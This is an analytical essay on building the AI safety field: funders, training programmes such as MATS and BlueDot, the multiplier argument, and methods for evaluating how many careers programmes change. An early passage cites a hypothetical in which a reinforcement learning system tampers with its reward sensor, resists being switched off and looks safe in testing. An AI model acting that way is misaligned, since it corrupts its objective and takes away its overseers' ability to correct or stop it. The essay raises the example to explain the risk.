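# The case for building the AI safety field, and the objections it has still to answer

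## What AI safety field-building is, and the argument for it

AI safety is the effort to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. It consists of technical research on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, along with policy, law and public communication. AI safety field-building means recruiting, training, connecting and funding the people who do this work, and running the institutions they need. Some writers call it capacity-building or movement building. It differs from direct work, which is research, policy or communication aimed at AI risk itself. For example, testing a model for deceptive behaviour is direct work, while running a fellowship that teaches scientists how to do such tests is field-building.

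In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky described the two dangers that concern the field most. Terrorists or authoritarian governments may misuse a very powerful technology, or a system may cause an accident because its designers specified its goal badly. He gives the example of a reinforcement learning system, which adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system could score highest by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching it off, and it might look perfectly safe in testing. Work on such problems has a different aim from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whatever the effect on safety. The frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) employ researchers of both kinds.

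### What field-builders do, and who pays them

Many people enter the field through a course. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, and its *About us* page reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people. Research fellowships involve some months of full-time work alongside experienced researchers. MATS is the best-known fellowship for technical research. GovAI, a research institute for AI policy, runs a three-month fellowship, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists a record 74 participants that year, in cohorts in Washington and London. University groups hold reading groups and retreats for students, and Kairos advises and funds the groups' organisers. The Curve, a conference, brings together people from opposing sides of the debate over AI. Constellation, in Berkeley, houses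 several safety organisations and their visitors in one building.

Career advisers help people individually. The largest of these services is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit. Its guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, also counts public communication as field-building, because a podcast or an online scenario is often a newcomer's first contact with the subject. Grants to individuals remove a financial obstacle. BlueDot Impact offers up to $20,000 for a quick project and between $20,000 and $200,000 to someone who wants to leave a job and move into the field.

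The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) as a member of its capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team works on global catastrophic risks in general, but now focuses mostly on AI. Its 11 staff make up a third of Coefficient's capacity for AI grantmaking. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and a number of university groups. One small team therefore funds most of the organisations just described, which is a reason for caution when one of them vouches for the value of another.

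Governments and companies also fund some of the work, mainly research. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have assembled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and had 60 grantees. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that a stock-market listing of Anthropic will soon lead to a surge of donations to AI safety.

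Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on catastrophic AI risk in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. The later figure is based on Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and estimated the size of each from its website, its staff's LinkedIn pages and its publications. A commenter said he had missed dozens of organisations, and he agreed to work on adding those the commenter named. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact gives a higher figure of "something like two to three thousand people". By any of these estimates, the field is small compared with the AI industry, which 80,000 Hours believes is growing faster in both money and staff.

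It is harder to say how much of the growth field-builders caused. A programme's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Large language models became famous in the same years and would have drawn some people to AI safety even without any courses. 80,000 Hours accepts this but holds that the field would have grown far less without active recruitment.

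### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called for capacity-building in *Superintelligence* (2014), when the field hardly existed. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the book's last chapter, he argued that an intellectual discovery mostly makes an answer arrive sooner. An earlier answer matters little in much of mathematics and philosophy, but it may matter a great deal in AI safety, where the answer is needed before superintelligent AI is built. Bostrom looked for activities that would do good under many different assumptions and in which extra effort would make a difference. He chose strategic analysis, the search for considerations that could overturn existing plans, and capacity-building, which meant assembling capable people, including well-informed donors, who could respond to new information as it came in. He also wanted someone to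 look after the young field's culture, so that its members would notice their errors and spread the corrections.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, thought AI safety work premature. He compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a real problem one day but was not one anybody could usefully work on now. Karnofsky partly agreed when he explained in 2016 why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and tractability had long been his main reservation about this one. Conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some technical problems were ready to be studied. Even if the early research turned out to be useless, he argued, the people who had done it would still be there, with the right training, when the danger came closer. He called fellowships with this purpose "pipeline building",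 but thought the field would grow best if the people in it were doing good and plausibly useful work in the meantime. He also feared doing damage, for instance by encouraging exaggerated press coverage that could lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether money can build a field. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed the histories of fields and movements that people had tried to grow, and found that the obvious methods (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres, student clubs) often work.

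Muehlhauser's most thorough case is bioethics. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions doctors did not want to spend their time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. When government commissions and courts looked for experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they found these people. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser puts the early funding at between $10 million and $20 million, and adds that the funders were lucky.

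Other cases cost more or owed less to funders. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on American geriatrics by 2012, more than twenty times the bioethics figure, though the two are in dollars of different years. It used much the same methods, and Muehlhauser found it hard to judge how efficiently the money was spent. In the conservative legal movement, donors commissioned a harsh report on their own strategy in 1980, believed it and moved their money, and the organisations they then backed did far better in court. The neoliberal economists followed a plan for decades, but their ideas also happened to suit large corporations, and Muehlhauser doubts that the plan would work as well for ideas without rich beneficiaries. Environmentalism grew mostly from below, helped by small donors and a good deal of chance.

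The fields of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects atom by atom) both stayed tiny. Their advocates courted the general public before they had done much science, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists and chemists responded by shutting them out. Muehlhauser cautions that the two fields may have failed simply because their central claims were doubtful. Their history is still relevant to AI safety, which also depends on the goodwill of a much larger neighbouring profession and has also made its case to the public.

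These histories support a narrower conclusion than funders might want. Muehlhauser chose them partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good sources existed, and he describes most of his findings as rough impressions. He suspects that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the foundations, but says it is hard to know. He also measures success by size and influence. People still dispute whether bioethics improved medicine, and a field meant to prevent a catastrophe could grow just as much without preventing it. The successful movements were also able to wait decades.

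### The multiplier argument

According to the multiplier argument, bringing several people into direct work does more good than doing the work yourself. In Bergal's simplest version, you can spend a little time either on direct work or on getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of her career. The second option nearly doubles what you achieve in your life. 80,000 Hours extends this from one friend to ten people, but gives the recruiter only a fraction of the credit for each, depending on what that person would have done otherwise.

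The arithmetic strongly favours recruiting when it takes little time. If a friend has ten working years, or 120 months, ahead of her, a month spent persuading her is made up in expected working time if it raises the chance that she joins by one part in 120. Bergal, however, asks her readers for much more than a month. She thinks that many of the people whom organisations such as Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring would have more impact if they instead founded or helped to start a capacity-building organisation. Someone who takes this advice gives up a career of direct work and has to replace all of it before there is any gain, so the example of the friend does not settle whether the advice is right.

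Both versions assume that the recruit is about as able as the recruiter. If the recruit is half as able, half of the gain is lost. Bergal's advice also assumes that the hires would be good at a different job, since organising events and founding institutions take different talents from research. When she put her claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, he said he did not know how many of these people had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider the move. Bergal says she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Her confidence comes partly from a period when she divided her time between technical grants and capacity-building grants, and came to think the capacity-building grants were several times more valuable. She does see better technical opportunities now than she did in 2021.

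The argument also requires that programmes can reliably influence people's careers. Bergal thinks the evidence shows they can, although careers might seem to depend too much on chance and temperament. She relies mainly on a 2023 survey in which people in the field told her team about their own careers.

80,000 Hours calls the distribution of talent heavy-tailed, meaning that the best performers produce far more than their colleagues. Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, yet the employer wants only one or two of them, and those have other offers. A programme that finds one more such person has done something valuable, even if most of its other participants contribute little. But this makes headcounts a poor measure of success, since a hundred recruits could be worth less than one would expect from the best three. 80,000 Hours also observes that the most capable people may be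 the easiest to put off, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

Finally, field-building has to be neglected, or one more person would add little. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, but only about 300 fellows for other roles. It also reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it. This is good evidence of a shortage of staff, but not of money. Bergal does not claim that money is short; she is troubled that funders are keener on this work than the people who might do it. An applicant and a donor could therefore reasonably make different decisions based on the same facts.

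The two main advocates, 80,000 Hours and Bergal, are less independent of each other than they look. 80,000 Hours quotes Bergal's advice with approval, thanks her for comments on a draft, and receives money from her team. Their agreement on all of this should count as roughly one informed opinion. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that people underrate capacity-building, but he puts more emphasis on getting those who do direct work to spend more of their time on it, because the two help each other. On his view, people only partly have to choose between research and recruiting.

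### One hundred careers from seven staff

80,000 Hours supports the argument with a calculation about BlueDot. With a staff of seven, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them held full-time jobs in AI safety. If its courses made each person in those jobs only about 10% more likely to join the field, that would be equivalent to being directly responsible for nearly 100 careers.

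The calculation works if "10% more likely" means 1.1 times as likely as before. Without BlueDot, about 909 people (1,000 divided by 1.1) would have joined, so BlueDot added about 91, or 13 for each of its seven staff. (An increase of ten percentage points for each of the 7,000 participants would give 700 additional people, which is plainly not what 80,000 Hours intends.) The 10% is assumed rather than measured, but BlueDot adds more people than it employs if the true figure is above 0.7%.

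The staff figure is already out of date. BlueDot Impact now reports a team of 20 and plans to reach 50 within a year. Dividing the same 91 careers by 20 staff gives between four and five each. This is somewhat unfair, since a larger team will presumably train more people in future, and the number of participants has already passed 10,000. But 80,000 Hours also leaves out the volunteers and facilitators who teach the courses and the alumni who will later leave the field, and acknowledges both omissions in a note. It doesn't count money either, and BlueDot has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants, so staff time is only part of what it takes to produce a career.

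If the field had just over a thousand people in 2025, and nearly a thousand BlueDot alumni work in it, then almost everyone in AI safety took a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. More likely, the field is larger than McAleese's count, as Erwan's estimate implies, or BlueDot's alumni hold jobs that McAleese would not have counted. Either way, the "careers" in the example and the "people" in the headcount may not refer to the same thing.

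The example misleads most when several programmes use it at once. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, told Bergal what had influenced him: helping to run an effective altruism group at his university, reading a book on existential risk, taking an early course on AI safety, joining the pilot of MATS, and flying from Australia to a workshop in Berkeley. If each of these was indispensable, the people behind each can truthfully say that he would not be in the field without them, and all five will count the same career. If any four would have been enough, removing one would change nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though together they brought him into the field. A funder who adds up the programmes' separate claims will get the wrong total in both cases, and will not know whether it is too high or too low without studying how the programmes overlap.

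Kidd went on to recruit others, but recruitment can enlarge the field without producing any research. If a field-builder brings in ten people who each bring in ten more, the field has grown by 110, and that growth is worth something only if enough of them turn to direct work soon enough. At present there is little sign that too many people are recruiting. The figures of 2,000 research fellows against 300 others suggest the opposite, and MATS exists to produce researchers. But if enough people followed Bergal's advice, the proportions would change, and the benefit of recruiting would depend increasingly on direct work that others had yet to do.

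### From participants to a lower risk

Behind every programme is a theory of change, a stated chain of causes from an activity to the result that it is meant to produce. For AI safety field-building the chain runs from a participant to a worker, from the worker to a piece of work, and from the work to a lower risk of catastrophe. A formula makes the links explicit:

V = N × (c × a × s × r × t − h)

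- V is the value of the programme, measured by how much it lowers the risk.
- N is the number of participants.
- c is the chance that a participant adds a worker whom the field would not otherwise have had.
- a is the share of those added workers whom the field can use.
- s is the chance that the people who build or govern AI use the resulting work.
- r is the value of the work if they do use it.
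- t is the share of that value which comes in time to matter.
- h is the harm that the programme does per participant.

One way to estimate c is a near-miss comparison between people a programme only just admitted and people it only just rejected. The value of a depends on absorption, the field's ability to turn newcomers into useful workers by giving them mentors, jobs and money, so a will tend to fall as N rises unless the number of mentors and jobs rises too. Fast growth can also lower r through dilution, a fall in the field's average quality or understanding. Part of h is acceleration, which happens when an activity makes powerful AI arrive sooner, for example when a safety programme trains someone who then does capabilities research. Bergal adds other harms, such as misrepresenting the ideas to a wide audience or empowering people who make the field worse, and judges that the good has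 outweighed them.

Because the five middle terms are multiplied together, a high value in one cannot make up for a near-zero value in another. A programme may be superb at changing careers and still achieve almost nothing if nobody uses the work. The harm is outside this product, so participants who never join the field can still cause harm. If h is larger than the other quantity in the brackets, V is negative, and a bigger programme does more damage than a small one. The BlueDot calculation supplies N and assumes a value for c. It leaves out whether anyone uses the alumni's work, what that work is worth and whether it comes in time, and it sets the harm at zero.

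V also leaves out money, staff time and the good that recruits would have done elsewhere, all of which a donor has to count when comparing field-building with something else. One commenter on Bergal's post raised the last of these, asking why a person with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should drop it for AI.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when talent is heavy-tailed. Suppose that in a class of ten, one student's work would be worth 10 and each of the others' would be worth 1. The star would have joined the field anyway, so her c is zero, while c for each of the other nine is 0.2. The average c is then 0.18 and the average value is 1.9, which gives a product of 0.34 per student. The true gain is nine students times 0.2 times 1, divided by ten, or 0.18. The product is nearly double the true gain because it credits the programme with a student it did not recruit. If the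 course had persuaded her to join, the product would be too low instead.

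## Estimating how many careers the programmes change

The first link in the chain is c, the chance that a participant adds a worker to the field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's training programmes in 2026 and split this chance into two questions, whether the person would have entered the field anyway and whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. A programme enlarges the field only if the answer to both is no.

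Suppose that 60 of a fellowship's 100 fellows have jobs in AI safety a year and a half later. If 50 of them would have found such jobs without it, the fellowship has changed ten careers. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled five of those ten jobs, it has added five workers to the field. That is five workers for 100 fellows, so c is 0.05, although the placement rate is 60%.

### What participants report

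Most of the evidence on the first question is people's accounts of their own careers. The largest collection is the 2023 survey that Bergal describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents had no list to choose from, and some gave answers such as a partner or their own curiosity. Even so, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course, but both were new in 2020–2022, the period the survey mostly covers.

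Bergal warns that her team found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the programmes themselves, and that people may think of a funder's grantees because the funder is asking. Even a perfect sample would not measure c, because the survey asks people who are mostly in the field already about their past, whereas c concerns what participants go on to do. If ten times as many people had taken the same courses and not joined the field, the 60% would hardly have changed.

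An "influence" can also mean several things. Bergal collected individual stories, which she admits she cherry-picked. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours was one of the things that led him to try a year of AI safety internships instead. Marius Hobbhahn studied for his degrees with AI safety in mind and was already doing research on a grant when he joined MATS, so he would probably have been in the field anyway. But he says Apollo Research, the organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient, thinks her friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. All three could truthfully name a programme or group as a major influence, but only Nanda's story is about someone who might otherwise have had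 a different career.

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS did not exist. Of those who answered, 24% would have been doing alignment research alone, 13% would have been doing it with a mentor, and 21% would have been working for a technology company outside the field. These answers deserve more weight than most because the scholars gave them before they had reason to be grateful to MATS. They suggest that over a third of the cohort were already alignment researchers of some kind. But the question covered only one winter. Some of those working for technology companies might have joined the field a year later, and some of those doing research alone might have given up.

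In a later survey of MATS alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. MATS reports these answers as one category, although "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Only 46% of alumni replied, so if the question applied to all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how the others would have answered. Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that anyone willing to do a research fellowship unpaid would probably have found another way into the field, and that MATS may therefore be reporting how well it selects people as if it were the programme's effect. Her suspicion is reasonable, but it does not follow for everyone. When MATS asked some earlier alumni why they would have accepted so little money, they mentioned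 savings, jobs to return to and the free housing and food.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. In every cohort for which it gives figures, at least 83% of respondents reported a job at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats this as an upper bound on its impact, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to reply. The job categories also overlap. Among the 18 respondents from the most recent cohort, 94% reported working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so the figures do not show how many people do safety work.

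When the alumni were also asked how MATS had helped them, they mentioned research and technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30) and connections (24), according to MATS's table. MATS nevertheless concludes that connections and the CV were more important than skills. The order matters for Thomas-Walters's second question, because someone with new skills may do work that nobody would otherwise have done, while a better CV may only decide which of two good candidates gets the job.

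Other programmes rely on participants' ratings. ARENA, which teaches technical skills for AI safety research, reports that participants' confidence that this was the right career for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10, but people who begin at 7.7 have mostly made up their minds. They also agreed strongly (8.7 out of 10) that the course had put them in a much better position to contribute, though participants can be wrong about this. The organisers of an advice service for farmers describe a similar case in a guest article for NextBillion, a site about business and development. More users were enthusiastic than critical, yet an evaluation that included a randomised trial showed that the service had failed in its main aim of teaching them better farming practices.

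AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018 and puts newcomers into research teams, commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Arb Research. Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The evaluator had no connection to the camp, although one of his colleagues had taken part in early editions. One critic complained that the evaluation mostly consisted of asking alumni what they thought. Arb cautioned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, and that some who seemed to make a leap may not have needed the camp. If only one in five of the new researchers owed their careers to the camp, the cost of each additional researcher would be $60,000 to $150,000, which might still be good value.

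### What the programmes publish

Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, and has no stake in any of them. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome. None had decided before a cohort began how it would measure success.

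Some of the most impressive figures came with the least explanation. BlueDot stated that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such a role or say how many graduates the figure was based on. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, published its figure of 90% of alumni working in AI safety or security only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship published its figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have published a complete external assessment. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggests that the camp commissioned it because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had no need to.

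Thomas-Walters audited only what programmes publish, and they may know more. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and was not on her list, had already prepared an impact assessment for a funding application, and her audit prompted it to make the assessment public. According to ML4Good, the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for the alumni who did not reply and a full cost per outcome, and the organisers chose their measures before they surveyed anyone. It has no comparison group, but they hope to add one for the next cohort. A bootcamp for around 20 people costs about €30,000. At that price, one additional worker would cost €30,000 if c is 0.05 and €150,000 if it is 0.01, and nobody yet knows which value is closer to the truth.

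Chris Clay assembled more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 he publicly asked for someone to work out what proportion of those alumni would have entered the field without a fellowship. As far as Thomas-Walters could discover, nobody has done so.

### How a near-miss study would work

All 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes regression discontinuity, a method that compares applicants just above the acceptance threshold with those just below it. For example, a hypothetical fellowship might give applicants scores between 40 and 90, admit everyone with at least 70, and check eighteen months later who is working full time in AI safety.

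| Score | Admitted? | Working in AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | No | 15% |
| 50–59 | No | 25% |
| 60–69 | No | 35% |
| 70–79 | Yes | 55% |
| 80–90 | Yes | 65% |

If each band has the same number of people, 60% of those admitted and 25% of those rejected work in the field. The fellowship explains only part of this 35-point gap, because applicants with higher scores are more likely to work in the field anyway. Among the rejected, the share rises by ten points from one band to the next. It rises by 20 points between the 60s and the 70s, where the admission line falls. Ten of those points are the ordinary difference between neighbouring bands, and the other ten are the estimated effect of the fellowship. The remaining 25 points of the gap come from the fellowship selecting stronger applicants.

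With real data, an analyst would fit one line to the results of the rejected applicants and another to those of the admitted ones, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. A simple near-miss comparison doesn't use fitted lines. Some applicants above the cut-off decline their place, and some below it get in from the waiting list. Suppose that 80% of those just above the cut-off attend, and 10% of those just below. The ten-point jump in jobs then comes from a 70-point jump in attendance, so attending raises the chance of a job by about 14 points (10 divided by 0.7) for the people whose attendance depended on the cut-off.

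The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff are much alike. Thomas-Walters supports this with 60 cases from LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. An anonymous senior researcher listed junior people from meetings before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and then rated how promising each seemed now. The average change was only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". These were one person's impressions of single meetings, reconstructed years later, and selection based on tests and written applications may well be more accurate. Still, the cases make it more plausible that the last person admitted and the first person rejected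 differ by little more than luck.

Some programmes have no single cutoff between accepted and rejected applicants. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable and scored most of the others on research skill, technical execution and soft skills. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who each ranked their candidates, and about 120 people received offers. The common score therefore decides only who may apply to mentors, and people ranked near 600th probably seldom get in. The useful cutoffs are at the bottom of each mentor's list of offers, and an analyst would have to combine dozens of them. Mentors may also choose for fit instead of following a ranking. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, a study of American medical fellowships, warns that regression discontinuity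 has limits when funders pass over high-scoring proposals in favour of ones that suit their priorities.

The comparison also needs a large sample. In the invented fellowship, 40% of applicants just below the line and 50% of those just above it end up in the field. With ten people on each side, that is a difference of one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, a study would need nearly 400 people on each side, all close to the line. Detecting an effect twice as large would take about 100 on each side. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time and ARENA about 30, so neither could produce a useful answer alone for many years. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data, but a pooled study estimates an average effect, so it may not show that one programme transforms careers while another does nothing.

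### What such studies have found in science

Economists and sociologists have used near-miss designs to study early-career research grants, which are also competitive awards to promising young people. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examined a Dutch scheme that ranks applicants by score and funds only those above a cutoff, as Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* explains. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the cutoff accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. The narrow winners were also 50% more likely to have become professors, according to Bol's *Inequality in science funding* (2018). *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the funding gap to winners having more resources to devote to further applications and losers no longer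 competing.

The effects on scientific output are smaller. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and found that a postdoctoral grant led to about one more publication in the following five years, an increase of 20%. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found that winners later brought in more research income but did not otherwise differ overall in their academic output, although women who won gained in citations and influence.

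*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) comes closest to addressing who stays in a field. It compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss made a scientist about 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by near-miss scientists who persisted were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% for the winners. The departure of weaker scientists did not seem to explain the whole difference.

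So a funding decision that depended on a few points in a score changed whether roughly one scientist in eight continued in that system. By comparison, the 91 additional people in 80,000 Hours's BlueDot example are 1.3% of the participants. The grant studies make an effect of that size easy to believe, but they cannot confirm it. The grants that Wang and colleagues studied averaged $1.3 million over five years and went to people who had already trained for about a decade. A free online course is a much weaker influence, but a student who has not yet chosen a career may be easier to influence.

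The grant studies also show two ways in which a near-miss study of fellowships could mislead. The first is that rejection can discourage applicants. LawrenceC has met people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a bootcamp rejected them. Someone who leaves the field because of a rejection might have stayed had the programme never existed, but her absence still raises the study's estimate of the programme's effect, which is then too high.

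The second is that rejected applicants find something else. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggest that NIH grants have limited effects partly because researchers who lose one find other funding. Someone whom MATS rejects may likewise join a different fellowship and end up in the same job. A near-miss study of MATS would then find almost no effect, even if neither the accepted nor the rejected applicants could have entered the field without a fellowship. A donor could correctly conclude from the study that a few more places at MATS would add little, but could not tell what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

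### The programmes' replies

Kidd replied publicly to the audit that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that many of them might have arrived eventually. An earlier start can count towards c as a fraction of a worker. Joining a year sooner adds a tenth of a worker if the person has ten useful years ahead, or a quarter if their work can matter for only four more years. But claims about speed need a comparison group as much as claims about numbers do, and Thomas-Walters pointed out that the time to a first job is easy to observe for both accepted and rejected applicants. The alumni's own estimates are modest, with 10% saying that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

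A harder objection is that the study would leave out the best participants. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good and similar programmes thinks that the top three in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A programme exists mainly for those few, but they are well above the cut-off, and the study would compare only applicants near it. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to those near the cut-off. She may be right on average, but Hobbhahn's case shows that a programme can change what a very able person does even when it does not bring him into the field.

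The strength of this objection depends on whether selectors can recognise the best people in advance. The ML4Good assessor has found that participants admitted with the lowest ratings almost never end up among the best. The anonymous researcher with the 60 cases had the opposite experience. If the assessor is right, a threshold study misses most of the value. If the researcher is right, some of the best people are close to the threshold, but they are so rare that a study would need an enormous sample to count them properly. Either way, the study cannot settle whether a programme should exist, but it can help to decide whether the programme should take 70 people instead of 60, which is often the decision a funder faces.

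Programmes also let small organisations spend less time sifting applications, because admission to a competitive fellowship indicates that someone is good. Thomas-Walters accepts this and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. This benefit does not belong in c, because it exists even if every fellow would have gone into AI safety anyway. Anyone who defends a programme on these grounds should compare it with cheaper ways to screen candidates.

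Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but none of these investigations is public. All else equal, he would prefer an independent evaluation by a capable team, but he doubts that many outsiders understand AI safety well enough to produce one. Coefficient's investigations may give it good reasons for its confidence, but other donors cannot inspect those reasons, and Coefficient has an interest in concluding that it chose its grants well. One commenter who funds similar projects urged Coefficient to publish at least part of the analysis for its largest grants, and this would help.

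The last reply is that there is no time. A commenter with a background in global health had proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and follow both groups. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, within a few years, and does not want to give up the best available cohort for a study. The mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious arguments against a randomised trial, but they have little force against the study Thomas-Walters proposes, which would leave admissions unchanged and look at cohorts whose results are already in.

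That study would still need safeguards. Applicants gave their details to apply for a place, so a programme needs their consent or another legal basis before using those details for research. A programme could also run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result. To prevent this, Thomas-Walters recommends that the organisers publish their definitions and methods before anyone sees the data, and that whoever records the outcomes not know who was admitted.

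### Whether someone else would have done the job

Even a flawless near-miss study would answer only the first question, because it would record which of a programme's applicants got jobs but would not track the candidates they were hired over. If an organisation has one vacancy and two equally good applicants, a programme that gets its own alumnus hired has changed two careers without adding anyone to the field. The other applicant may leave the field, or may take a different job in AI safety and perhaps displace a third person. A programme can add people if the vacancy would otherwise have stayed open, or if the newcomer creates jobs, as Hobbhahn did when he founded Apollo.

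The answer therefore varies by type of job and is probably least favourable for junior researchers, who are in better supply than mentors and managers. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this question. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that, in 15 of its headhunting cases, the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. That makes the introductions valuable, but without them the employers might have hired someone just as good.

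She thinks it would help a lot to ask managers, at the moment of hiring, who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Employers could also report how long vacancies stay open and how often they have to advertise them again. Until they do, the evidence on c covers only its first half, whether people would have entered the field without the programmes. Many people credit the programmes with influencing their careers, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have entered anyway. There is no published evidence on whether their jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

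## Checking whether the field can use the people it attracts

Someone who joins AI safety only because of a programme contributes little if nobody can supervise, employ or fund her. The next link in the chain, a, is the share of such people the field can put to use, which depends on what else the field is short of.

Suppose a field has 25 experienced researchers who can each supervise four juniors, so it can use 100 juniors. If programmes train 160, the placement rate is 100/160, or about 63%. But a donor who pays to train one more junior gets almost nothing, because no supervisor has time for him, while a 26th supervisor would put four idle juniors to work at once. The placement rate is an average over people already trained, so a donor can't judge from it alone how much the next person would add.

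Real fields are less rigid. A very good newcomer may need no supervision, or may take a place from someone weaker, so the field gains the difference between what the two would contribute. Juniors also become seniors, and one who starts supervising after three years opens four places. Training too many juniors now can therefore help the field later, if they stay in it while they wait and there is enough time left.

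### Two thousand fellows and a few hundred new jobs

Kairos and Constellation estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, which matches the lower end of Erwan's estimate of how many people work in AI safety. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to be a MATS fellow grow 1.8-fold each year and applications to be a mentor 2.2-fold, but the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. McAleese's figures imply that the whole field's technical staff grew at a similar rate, doubling in three years, or 26% a year.

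If a field of 3,000 people, the top of Erwan's range, grows by 25% in a year, it gains 750 jobs, fewer than four for every ten research fellows. If the field has only the 1,100 people McAleese counted, it gains 275, or about one for every seven fellows.

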